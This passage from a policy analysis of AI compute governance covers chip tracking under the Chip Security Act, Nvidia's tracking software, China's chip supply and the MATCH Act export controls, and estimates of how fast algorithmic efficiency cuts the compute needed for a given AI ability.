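Congress is close to requiring the least ambitious of these mechanisms. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Pass the Chip Security Act*. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that by November 11, 2026, the Senate's version of the annual defense bill included the act and two others on chip exports, though the Trump administration had not endorsed them.

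Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on December 3 the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed agreed to include all three bills in the final defense package. Her sources said the bills had changed very little. Congress still had to publish and pass the package, but it has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a June version of the act by one of its sponsors, gives the Commerce Department 210 days to report on possible verification mechanisms and a year to finish its rule. After that, every data-center AI chip sent abroad would need a way to verify that it had not been diverted. Acceptable methods would include signal-delay checks, periodic inspections, and regular statements from an American company that all its chips were accounted for. A rule that accepted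 only the statements would be far weaker than one that required the signal checks.

The department could also keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip. For chips outside the United States, that would be close to the register Belfield wants.

The amendment would do much less against a developer that broke a safety rule. It exempts chips inside the United States, where most of the largest developers train. It does not direct the department to require an off-switch, a lock that lets the chip work only in approved places, or any physical change to the chip. The department could also waive the requirements, after giving Congress 30 days' notice, if they burdened American competitiveness too much. So the act would help officials find a diverted chip, but they would still need someone there to seize or disconnect it.

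Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor and former physicist, told Reuters in 2025 that his bill would also stop unlicensed chips from starting up. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026), he now plans to propose licenses separately next year, requiring each advanced chip to verify its license before connecting.

### Nvidia's own tracking software

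Nvidia has begun to track chips before any law requires it. On November 30, 2026, it announced that neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the customer installs a program on its servers that reads data about the chips and sends it to an Nvidia service. On the two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the software also uses cryptography to confirm that the hardware is genuine. Nvidia says it will also keep inspecting customers' sites in person.

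The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Nvidia. By the end of 2025 the company had sold chips with the computing power of over 13 million H100s, so the tracked GPUs are probably no more than a few percent of the total, even if they are all among the newest. Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or what penalties a customer would face.

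Nvidia has strong leverage over companies that want more chips. Tom's Hardware reported that earlier in November Nvidia told cloud companies in Southeast Asia they would have to enroll to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to its chips. But a neocloud that has stopped buying, or never meant to buy again, has little to lose by refusing to cooperate.

Alphabet reportedly tracks its own TPUs in a similar way to protect them from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. So a developer that designs its own chips could probably give a regulator the same kind of data, but the regulator would be relying on the developer's own records.

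### Spoofing, lost sales and security holes

In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) argues that smugglers would fake or disable location signals, while honest companies would pay for the system and deal with false alarms. He also says that a chip's location means little without context, because a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

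He is right about context, so customers' identities and the use of the chips need separate checks. His point about faking is strongest against software that simply reports its own position. A signal-delay check is harder to fool because a distant chip's reply can't arrive faster than light, although a smuggler might still attack the software or the key that identifies the chip. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the act, concedes that software checks are weaker than tamper-proof hardware, but replies that a large data center would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips at once. The checks are therefore more useful against a cluster big enough for a large training run than against someone with a few servers.

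Nvidia's trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, opposed the act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nobody put that in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it. Nvidia now requires some customers to use tracking software. This is stronger evidence that tracking is feasible, but it does not show that the software would work against a customer determined to deceive it.

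Tracking could also reduce American companies' sales. When China's regulators summoned Nvidia in 2025 over the security of its H20 chip, they cited American lawmakers' call for tracking, according to Fortune (2025). ITI, a technology trade group, warns in Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that the act could deepen distrust among allies too. It objects especially to a later version that raised the possibility of checks on what customers run on their chips. Those checks would help safety regulators more than location data would, but they would probably also hurt foreign sales more.

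The threat to sales in China is smaller than it was. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue there, though Eastland reports that Nvidia's weaker chips still brought in $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended in October. Tracking might even help sales elsewhere. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company that sells in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would gladly adopt Nvidia's software if it helped his customers get export approval. Huizenga's amendment also calls for the Commerce Department to consider whether it could relax export rules for chips that can be tracked.

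Critics worried about security compare chip tracking to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government plan for an encryption chip with a built-in back door for officials. *The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies for the bill, responds that the bill's text rules out requiring a kill switch or a geofence, which disables a chip outside an approved area. This is a good defense of the bill, since a chip that responds to a signal gives a hacker far less to exploit than one that can be shut down remotely. The defense doesn't cover renewable licenses, which are kill switches because a regulator can disable a chip by refusing to renew its license.

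Petrie and colleagues, who proposed the guard processor, suggest that a chip's license should need approval from all or a majority of a chosen group of governments. Requiring all of them to approve would let any one government shut a developer down by refusing to renew the license, while requiring only a majority would prevent that. Another idea is to let chips run unless several governments agree to disable them. This would delay a cut-off, because a developer could keep training while the governments argued over whether it had broken the rules. Ansari notes that nobody has worked out in detail how to share the power to disable chips.

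## Whether advanced chip production will stay in a few hands

A refusal by TSMC or Nvidia to supply a developer, or a lock built into its chips, constrains the developer only if it can't get comparable chips elsewhere. Only China is building a complete alternative. Huawei designs AI chips, the foundry SMIC manufactures them, and CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is trying to supply the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) they need. Whether a developer cut off by the United States and its allies could rely on these companies depends on how many chips they can make.

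### How much China produces

Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips, with the rated computing power of about 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. The computing power of Huawei's chips would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of the estimated range. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's domestic AI computing power, which puts China's domestic total at roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

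Other estimates are similar or lower. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites a calculation that Huawei will produce 1 to 2% as much AI computing power as the United States in 2026. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire assumed that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026 and still estimated its output at 4% of Nvidia's, falling to 2% in 2027. McGuire and Epoch AI both rely on Huawei's and Nvidia's published product plans, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

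A share as small as 4% is reassuring if the worry is that a rival will overtake developers who follow the rules, but much less so if a single model trained with 10^26 FLOP is already dangerous. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips have slow memory and are suited to processing prompts during inference. The other half add up to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, enough on paper for fifteen clusters of 32,000. In practice they would do less, because Huawei's software is immature. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Even at half the chips' rated speed, though, China could fill seven such clusters from one year's production.

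### Lithography, yield and memory

China's advanced chip production depends on foreign parts that it can no longer buy legally. SMIC prints its best chips with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, because the Netherlands does not let ASML sell the more precise extreme ultraviolet (EUV) ones to China. To draw lines finer than the light allows in one pass, SMIC exposes the same layer several times, which is slow and adds errors. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC's process to stay about twice as dense through 2030.

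SMIC also has a lower yield, the share of chips that work. Industry insiders put it at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. With half the density and half the yield, a SMIC wafer holds roughly a quarter as many working transistors as a TSMC wafer.

Low yield also limits how large SMIC can make each die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. If defects land at random with density D, a die of area A has no defects with probability e^(−DA). Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimeter phone processor with a 70% yield. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800-square-millimeter dies would work. By the same formula, cutting a die from 665 to 400 square millimeters raises the yield from about 18% to 35%. Huawei made a cut of that size between its 2025 and 2026 chips, and McGuire points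 out that the newer chip has less computing power.

SMIC could make more processors than Huawei can use. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, enough for tens of millions of Huawei dies a year if SMIC made nothing else on those lines. Huawei's output is limited more by the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which the United States bars SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron from selling to China. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks before the ban took effect, and Epoch AI expects them to use up the last of these in 2026.

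Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips would use Chinese HBM, and that estimate may be too high. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reported in November that no Chinese manufacturer could yet produce HBM in volume and CXMT's most advanced version was reportedly still in trial production. Huawei says it designs its own HBM but doesn't say who makes it.

Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) alone, its gap with Nvidia in total computing power produced would narrow by 2028 but remain enormous. Nvidia's advantage in that total equals its advantage in memory supply multiplied by its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory.

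| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power produced | About 200 times | About 100 times |

Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, while Nvidia would make nearly 100 million. Even if smugglers brought in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as Chinese factories supplied, which Epoch AI calls implausible, Huawei's output would reach only about 11 million.

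Epoch AI also worked out an optimistic case for 2030, in which Chinese factories devote 18 times as many wafers to HBM as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. But those Huawei chips would have about as much computing power as all the AI chips running in the world at the end of 2025. So China could remain far behind the United States and still train, on chips it made itself, any model that American companies could train in 2025.

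### New designers and new factories

Most new competitors in AI chips don't give developers a way around the chokepoint. Google, Amazon and Microsoft design their own chips, but they mostly use the same foundry and memory makers as Nvidia, so a rule on factories would also cover their chips. Samsung and Intel could become real alternatives to TSMC for AI chips, but their home governments, South Korea and the United States, are two of the five Belfield relies on for his export agreement.

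China also has many chip designers. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that at least nine have shipped or taken orders for more than 10,000 AI chips, and that Alibaba has delivered over 100,000 of one model. These companies compete with Huawei for scarce memory, so for now they mostly divide China's output among more firms.

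The companies that could weaken the chokepoint are those adding factories or tools, namely SMIC, CXMT, Huawei (which is building its own fabs) and Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment. According to CSIS, scientists in Shenzhen have reportedly built an EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers and parts from older ASML machines. Epoch AI doubts that China's own advanced lithography machines will be ready before 2030. Barnett considers a new manufacturing method that needs no giant factory possible but unlikely soon, because new methods have taken decades to mature.

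Developers outside China can't rely on Huawei for chips yet. Eric Xu, one of the company's leaders, has said that its chips now outsell Nvidia's in China but that Huawei can't make enough to meet even Chinese demand, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. The company supplies only a few foreign customers.

### Whether export controls speed up the rival supply

Some critics think American controls on chips and equipment are creating the competitor they were meant to prevent. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* argues that Chinese firms can't plan billion-dollar projects around American chips that the next rule change may take away, so they invest in alternatives they control.

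According to CSIS, Chinese firms supplied 10 to 15% of the chipmaking equipment sold in China before the controls, 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. The broker Bernstein has lower figures, Hindustan Times reports, but they also show the share rising, from under a tenth in 2021 to just over a quarter in 2026. The research firm TrendForce expects domestic chips to take half of China's AI chip market in 2026.

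These shares are weaker evidence than they look. If a country buys 80 foreign chips and 20 domestic ones, and a ban cuts the foreign chips to 20, the domestic share rises from 20% to 50% even though the country makes no more chips than before. CSIS also says the equipment makers' gains probably came mostly from factories producing older kinds of chips, and a machine that can help make a car's microcontroller may not be usable for making an AI processor.

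Supporters of the controls point out that China was seeking independence long before the controls began. FDD (2025), a Washington research institute, dates the drive to 2014. But CSIS's account of the drive supports the critics. The government put an estimated $150 billion into it and aimed for China to make 70% of the chips it uses by 2025, yet reached only about 30%. Chinese companies preferred foreign chips and tools because they were better. The controls meant that a foreign supplier might be cut off at any time, so these companies had a reason to buy Chinese products. This gave Chinese chip and tool makers the customers that subsidies had not.

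Nobody can observe how China would have developed without the controls. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* discusses China's rise in solar panels and electric vehicles, and warns against using anecdotes from such industries to judge whether controls work. Without the chip controls, Huawei would most likely have kept ordering processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Chinese developers would then have much more computing power today, but it would come from companies that an international safety agreement could cover. Chinese toolmakers would have had fewer customers.

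Bans on Nvidia's chips probably help Huawei by sending it customers, while bans on HBM and EUV machines limit how many it can serve. Huawei's limited output is strong evidence that the bans on inputs work. There is less reason to think that selling China more finished chips would now make it dependent on them again. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, but Chinese officials had already begun steering companies toward domestic chips. ServerNews reports that the early shipments made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data center revenue, and according to Eastland, Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 in China. McGuire had thought Beijing was refusing a weaker Nvidia chip to bargain for better ones. The H200's poor sales make that less convincing, although delays in American approval also held them back.

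Conditional access should give a country less reason to build its own supply than a flat ban does, because a government that accepts the safety rules can keep buying chips. This works only if the government believes whoever controls the chips will apply the rules fairly. China has little reason to believe that after years of restrictions it could not get lifted by adopting any safety practice.

### Equipment controls and the MATCH Act

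Governments can try to keep chip production concentrated by restricting exports of the machines that make chips. The Netherlands stopped ASML from selling EUV machines to China in 2019. Japan and the Netherlands adopted controls similar to the American ones of October 2022, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*. The Dutch extended theirs to the best DUV machines in 2023. Chinese firms bought the machines that remained on sale, and their share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024. By one estimate, Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

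The MATCH Act would close most of that gap. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) describes the Senate version. The United States would have 150 days to persuade its allies to match its restrictions, with a possible 90-day extension. If diplomacy failed and more delay would seriously harm national security, the Commerce Department would itself have to restrict certain foreign companies' sales to China. The bill covers immersion DUV machines, the kind SMIC uses to make its most advanced chips.

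Mondaq reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in 2026 with overwhelming support. Like the Chip Security Act, it is set to go into the annual defense package, which Congress had not yet passed in early December. Negotiators softened a part of the Senate bill that would have required officials to deny licenses for repairing machines at designated Chinese factories. Eastland reports that ASML and other companies would now need American permission for such repairs but would not face an outright ban.

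The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in November that his government wanted to stop the bill. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, and toolmakers use such revenue to pay for the research that keeps them ahead of Chinese competitors. ASML's finance chief argues that the bill would speed up China's own development. The bill would also hurt ordinary industry, because China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometer chips and couldn't expand that production without new DUV machines. Those chips go into cars and consumer electronics.

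The act would probably affect AI chip production mainly by limiting the supply of memory. SMIC already has its DUV machines and can make more processors than Huawei has memory for. CXMT, which also works without EUV, runs three factories that can each make around 100,000 wafers a month, and it has plans that could take its total past 600,000. If it can't buy the machines to fill the new factories, the HBM shortage will last longer. The act would come too late to block any machines that CXMT has already received, and Chinese toolmakers would gain even more customers.

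Huawei is also taking a route that neither the existing controls nor an extension to DUV would block. It plans to stack and bond two layers of processor circuits to fit more transistors into the same area without finer printing. Epoch AI found that much of the bonding equipment is outside the export controls. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of this equipment, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. Huawei doesn't expect to use the method in its AI chips until 2030, and stacking large, hot processors is much harder than stacking the phone chips it is practicing on.

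### Two supply chains

If China builds a supply chain that needs nothing from the American side, no single group of governments will be able to make every developer's access to chips depend on following safety rules. The United States and its allies could still set conditions for developers that use Nvidia's, Google's or Amazon's chips, but not for a Chinese developer that trains on Huawei's. The Chinese government could set conditions for that developer, and its position would be at least as strong as theirs, because it would have one main foundry, one main memory maker and one dominant designer under its own laws.

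Once Huawei had chips to spare, developers in other countries could buy from it instead of Nvidia. A company in the Gulf that Nvidia refused for skipping safety tests could order from Huawei, unless China imposed the same condition. Either bloc would then lose customers if its rules were stricter than the other's.

To prevent that, the blocs would have to agree on common conditions and let each other check them. Two supply chains would still have few enough factories for inspectors to watch, and Barnett thinks new chips are much easier to track than those already sold. But inspectors would also have to account for the chips each side made before the agreement, and China is adding roughly a million H100-equivalents a year to that stock.

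## How fast the computing power needed for a given ability falls

The same million H100-equivalents will train better models next year than they do today, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with fewer operations. Some of the gain comes from better training methods and some from better data, but researchers usually call all of it algorithmic efficiency. They measure it by fixing a level of performance and tracking how the least compute any model has needed to reach it changes from year to year. For example, if the least compute needed to train a model that passes a certain exam fell from 10^25 FLOP in 2024 to 2 × 10^24 in 2025, researchers would call that an efficiency gain of 5× a year.

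Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with the much older GPT-3. The two models took about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Epoch AI uses the MMLU scores of other GPT models to estimate how much more compute the old methods would have needed to match it, and calculates that the compute needed fell 2× to 5× a year. One pair of models is weak evidence, though, and attempts to measure a trend over many models have produced figures from 3× to 60×.

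### Estimates from 3× to 60× a year

The 3× figure is the oldest. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) compared how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted the next word in three standard collections of text. They used a scaling law in which a model's error is A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and A, B, α and β are constants. They assumed that better methods have the same effect as increasing N and D by a fixed percentage each year. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two gains multiply. For example, if a year's progress made each parameter count for 1.5 times as much and each word of data for 1.8 times as much, a developer could match last year's error with 2.7 times less compute.

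A comparison of about 90 versions of this model gave an estimate that the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, cites a 2024 study for a similar range of 2 to 6.

The estimate covers pre-training only, so it leaves out reasoning methods and other post-training gains. Ho and colleagues also warn against extending the trend over many years. The trend implies a gain of 22,000× between 2014 and 2023, but they found no gain as large as 10,000× in their data.

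Long comparisons are difficult with ordinary benchmarks, because models soon score close to the maximum. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by using 1,324 scores to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the expected score climbs toward 100% as ability pulls ahead. They then assumed that

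ability = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is how much ability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods and data.

Estimating k requires models that share methods and data but differ in compute. Three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models of their day, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer keeping ability constant could therefore let k × ln(F) fall by 0.297 a year, which cuts the compute needed, F, by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

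That result depends on twelve Llama models. The first two generations give 5× and 4× a year, and the third gives 20×. Including the uncertainty within each generation, the range is 1× to 50× a year. Ho and colleagues distrusted the third generation's figure but had no strong reason to drop it. When they tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9× a year.

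The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It also published the draft treaty, whose low compute limits are easier to defend if efficiency rises quickly. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses no formula linking ability to compute. It compares models released from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several scores, it takes every model that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier one and fits a line through them. The slope of the line gives the yearly gain.

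The estimated fall is 8.6× a year at a score of 20, based on eight such models, and about 30,000× a year at a score of 45, based on six. Epoch AI treats the second figure as an obvious outlier. MIRI's average over nine scores, weighted by its own judgment, is 57×, which it rounds to 60×. Without the score of 45, the average would be about 25×. The median over all twelve scores, 16×, is the better summary of MIRI's data because it is much less sensitive to a single outlier.

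MIRI checked the trend against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train and did better on tests. At that pace, the compute needed would fall about 40-fold a year. But both models were among the most efficient of their time, and the newer one writes so much more text per answer that it costs more to run.

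One reader objected that the high numbers came from two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods. MIRI reran the analysis without them and got a weighted average of 44× and the same median of 16×, and the reader withdrew the claim. The reader still thought the estimate was too high, partly because developers tune newer models to the benchmarks, but the two made similar forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. MIRI predicted that by September 29, 2026 somebody would match its score with a twentieth of that compute, and the reader predicted about a thirteenth.

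MIRI's best guess, after weighing other studies, is that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 20 each year. In a 2026 review, Epoch AI estimated a factor of 10, counting both pre-training and post-training, and called the evidence "pretty shoddy".

| Estimate | Data | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 231 models, 2012–2023, word prediction | 3× | 1.8× to 6.3× (95% interval) |
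| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 179 models on 38 benchmarks | 6× | 1× to 50× across Llama generations |
| MIRI, 2025 | Models from 2023–2025, average of ten benchmarks | 16× (median) or 57× (weighted average) | 2× to 200× around its best guess of 20× (80% interval) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Judgment based on published estimates | 10× | 2× to 50× (80% interval) |

The four estimates are not fully independent. Anson Ho led the first two studies and wrote Epoch AI's review, and MIRI took its compute figures from Epoch AI. The disagreement had not shrunk by October 2026, when Tadepalli reported in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude.

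### Why the estimates differ

Part of the gap comes from the choice of test. Word prediction measures what pre-training achieves, while the index that MIRI used leans toward recent benchmarks and tasks in which a model uses software tools. MIRI concedes that hardly anyone trained models for such tasks two years earlier. Old models score badly partly for that reason, which makes progress look faster. Some newer models have also seen benchmark questions during training.

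Reasoning models also complicate the measurement. They reach high scores partly by computing for longer on each question, but MIRI records their best score and counts only the compute used in training. A developer using such a model has to pay for the extra computing each time. MIRI thinks this matters little for the worst dangers because harmful tasks often cost little to run, and it cites a study in which language models produced working cyberattack tools for about $24 each.

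The studies also measure different things. MIRI measures catching up, meaning how soon after somebody reaches an ability somebody else can reach it with less compute. The main estimates by Ho and colleagues measure leading, meaning how much better the most capable models would get each year if developers' compute did not grow. Catching up is probably easier, because a follower knows that the goal is reachable, may learn the leader's methods, and can train on the output of the leader's model. The catch-up rate is more relevant to a regulator who worries about copies of an ability that already exists.

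In distillation, a new model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Counting only the smaller model's compute gives a gain of more than 30×, but this leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their 2025 estimate for this reason. MIRI included them because developers who want to catch up will use whatever models exist.

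MIRI's choice suits the question of who could build a dangerous model soon after the leaders, but it assumes that the follower has access to the teacher model. A developer can't distill a model that its owner keeps private, and Anthropic reportedly cut off OpenAI employees' access to its Claude models. Distillation also doesn't let a follower overtake its teacher with the same small amount of compute.

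Most challengers have far fewer chips than the leaders, which gives them a strong reason to distill. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. But distillation may explain less of the gap between the estimates than one would expect. Ho and colleagues included distilled models when they tried a direct method much like MIRI's, and got a median of about 10× a year. MIRI notes that their results changed little whether or not those models were included.

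Epoch AI also doubts that better algorithms alone could explain gains this large. At 10× a year, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as those behind GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Epoch AI suggests that developers' move to heavily filtered and often machine-written training text also contributed, and that some of the improved methods help more in larger training runs.

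### Gains that depend on the size of the run

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, an older design, with various amounts of compute to test how efficiency gains change with scale. A modern transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extrapolating the results for both designs to 10^23 FLOP gives an advantage of more than 20,000×, equivalent to a gain of 2.2× a year.

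Most of that advantage came from two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of training data. The many smaller improvements tested added little. But Gundlach's largest experiments used only about 10^18 FLOP, so the figure for 10^23 is a projection across five powers of ten. The experiments also did not test post-training or the effect of better data.

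If Gundlach is right, a developer with a small cluster gains much less from recent methods than a developer with a large one, and the general rates overstate how quickly small runs can reach a given ability. Ho and colleagues assumed in their 2025 study that the rate is the same at every scale, and said they lacked the data to test this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the same assumption as a weakness of current estimates and calls for measurements at several scales. Better data and distillation may help small models more than new designs do, so it is hard to guess how far off the general rates are.

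### From 10^26 FLOP to 750 chips

The rates become easier to compare in a formula. If the first model with some ability took C0 FLOP, and the compute needed shrinks by a factor of g each year, then after t years a developer can match it with

C(t) = C0 / g^t

The computing power needed falls to a chosen amount C after t = ln(C0/C) / ln(g) years. With C0 = 10^26 and g = 3, a developer needs 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two, and 10^25 after 2.1 years.

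The table applies this to three amounts of computing. The first, 10^25 FLOP, is the EU's threshold. The second, 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, is what 750 H100s can do in 90 days at the useful rate assumed earlier. The third, 5 × 10^22 FLOP, is what 16 H100s, the most the draft treaty would leave unmonitored, can do in the same time.

| Yearly gain (g) | Years until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Years until 750 H100s are enough | Years until 16 H100s are enough |
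|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1 | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| 6× | 1.3 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 10× | 1.0 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| 16× | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 60× | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Suppose an ability first appears in January 2027, in a model that took 10^26 FLOP on 32,000 H100s. If the computing power needed falls 3× a year, somebody with 750 H100s could reproduce it around the middle of 2030. At 6× a year, they could do so in early 2029, and at 60×, by the end of 2027. A cluster of 750 H100s cost about $23 million at 2025 prices, so many more organizations could afford one than could afford 32,000 chips. It draws about 1.1 megawatts before cooling, so a regulator would have to look for much smaller sites.

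These dates could shift by years because g is uncertain. Across Epoch AI's range of 2× to 50×, the wait for 750 H100s is between 1.0 and 5.4 years.

The last column is the least reliable because it assumes that the trend holds until the computing power needed has fallen by a factor of 2,000. Ho and colleagues said in 2024 that their work gave no compelling evidence that developers could train extremely small models to match much larger ones, and Gundlach's experiments are another reason for doubt. The second column assumes a fall by a factor of only 43, which is closer to the gains that MIRI could observe directly between 2023 and 2025.

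The formula also assumes that g stays constant. It probably varies over short periods, since Gundlach and colleagues found that progress comes in jumps separated by long stretches of small refinements. AI systems that do AI research could change g more. Tadepalli modeled whether such research could keep speeding itself up without more chips or more people, and it did in 49% of his simulations. The rate of efficiency gains was the biggest source of uncertainty. Research kept speeding itself up in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest gains and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

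Tadepalli's model covers the compute used to run AI researchers but not the chips they would need for experiments and for training new models. Epoch AI thinks a shortage of those chips would probably prevent a runaway speedup in research, because many improvements can be confirmed only in large runs. If research did speed up, though, every date in the table would be earlier.

### Cheaper and faster chips

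The formula counts operations, and the price of each operation also falls. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that the compute a dollar buys has grown about 1.5× a year for six decades. Sastry and colleagues reported a slightly lower figure for AI chips, 1.3× to 1.4×. If compute per dollar grows by a factor of h each year, the cost of reaching a fixed ability falls by a factor of g × h each year.

Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability threefold each year (g = 3), the same ability would cost $1 million after 3.9 years. If computing power per dollar also grows 1.5-fold each year (h = 1.5), the wait falls to 2.8 years. At g = 60, cheaper chips shorten the wait by only about five weeks, from 1.04 years to 0.94. Cheaper chips therefore matter a good deal at the lowest estimate of efficiency gains but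 hardly at all at the highest.

Faster chips let a developer perform the same number of operations with fewer chips. About 300 of Nvidia's GB200s would do the work of the 750 H100s and draw about 0.6 megawatts instead of 1.1.

The falling prices that AI companies charge for using their models are not a third source of gains. MIRI found that the price per word for a given score on its index had fallen by 37× a year at the median, but this figure combines the effects of better methods, cheaper chips and stronger competition. It also ignores how many more words newer models produce. Gundlach and colleagues accounted for the extra words and found that the cost of a given benchmark performance fell by 5× to 10× a year. When they included only openly released models and removed the effect of hardware prices, the fall was about 3× a year.

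That figure matches the one that Ho and colleagues found for training in 2024, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the match is a coincidence. It attributes most of the fall in running costs to distilling large models into smaller ones, which a company can do each year without making the original large model any cheaper to train. Prices are therefore weak evidence for the g in the table, unless the person catching up can also distill.

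The largest developers benefit from the same improvements, and they keep buying more chips. *From AGI to ASI* multiplies the gains from hardware, spending and methods, and conservatively estimates that effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) grows about 10× a year. By the time a cluster of 750 H100s can reproduce an ability, the largest developers will have moved well beyond it.

### Dangerous abilities

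The rates above come from tests of word prediction, general knowledge, mathematics, coding and similar skills. A safety regulator would want to know, for example, the least compute needed to produce a model that can help an amateur make a pathogen. None of the estimates in the table measures that, and the compute needed for such an ability could fall faster or slower than these rates.

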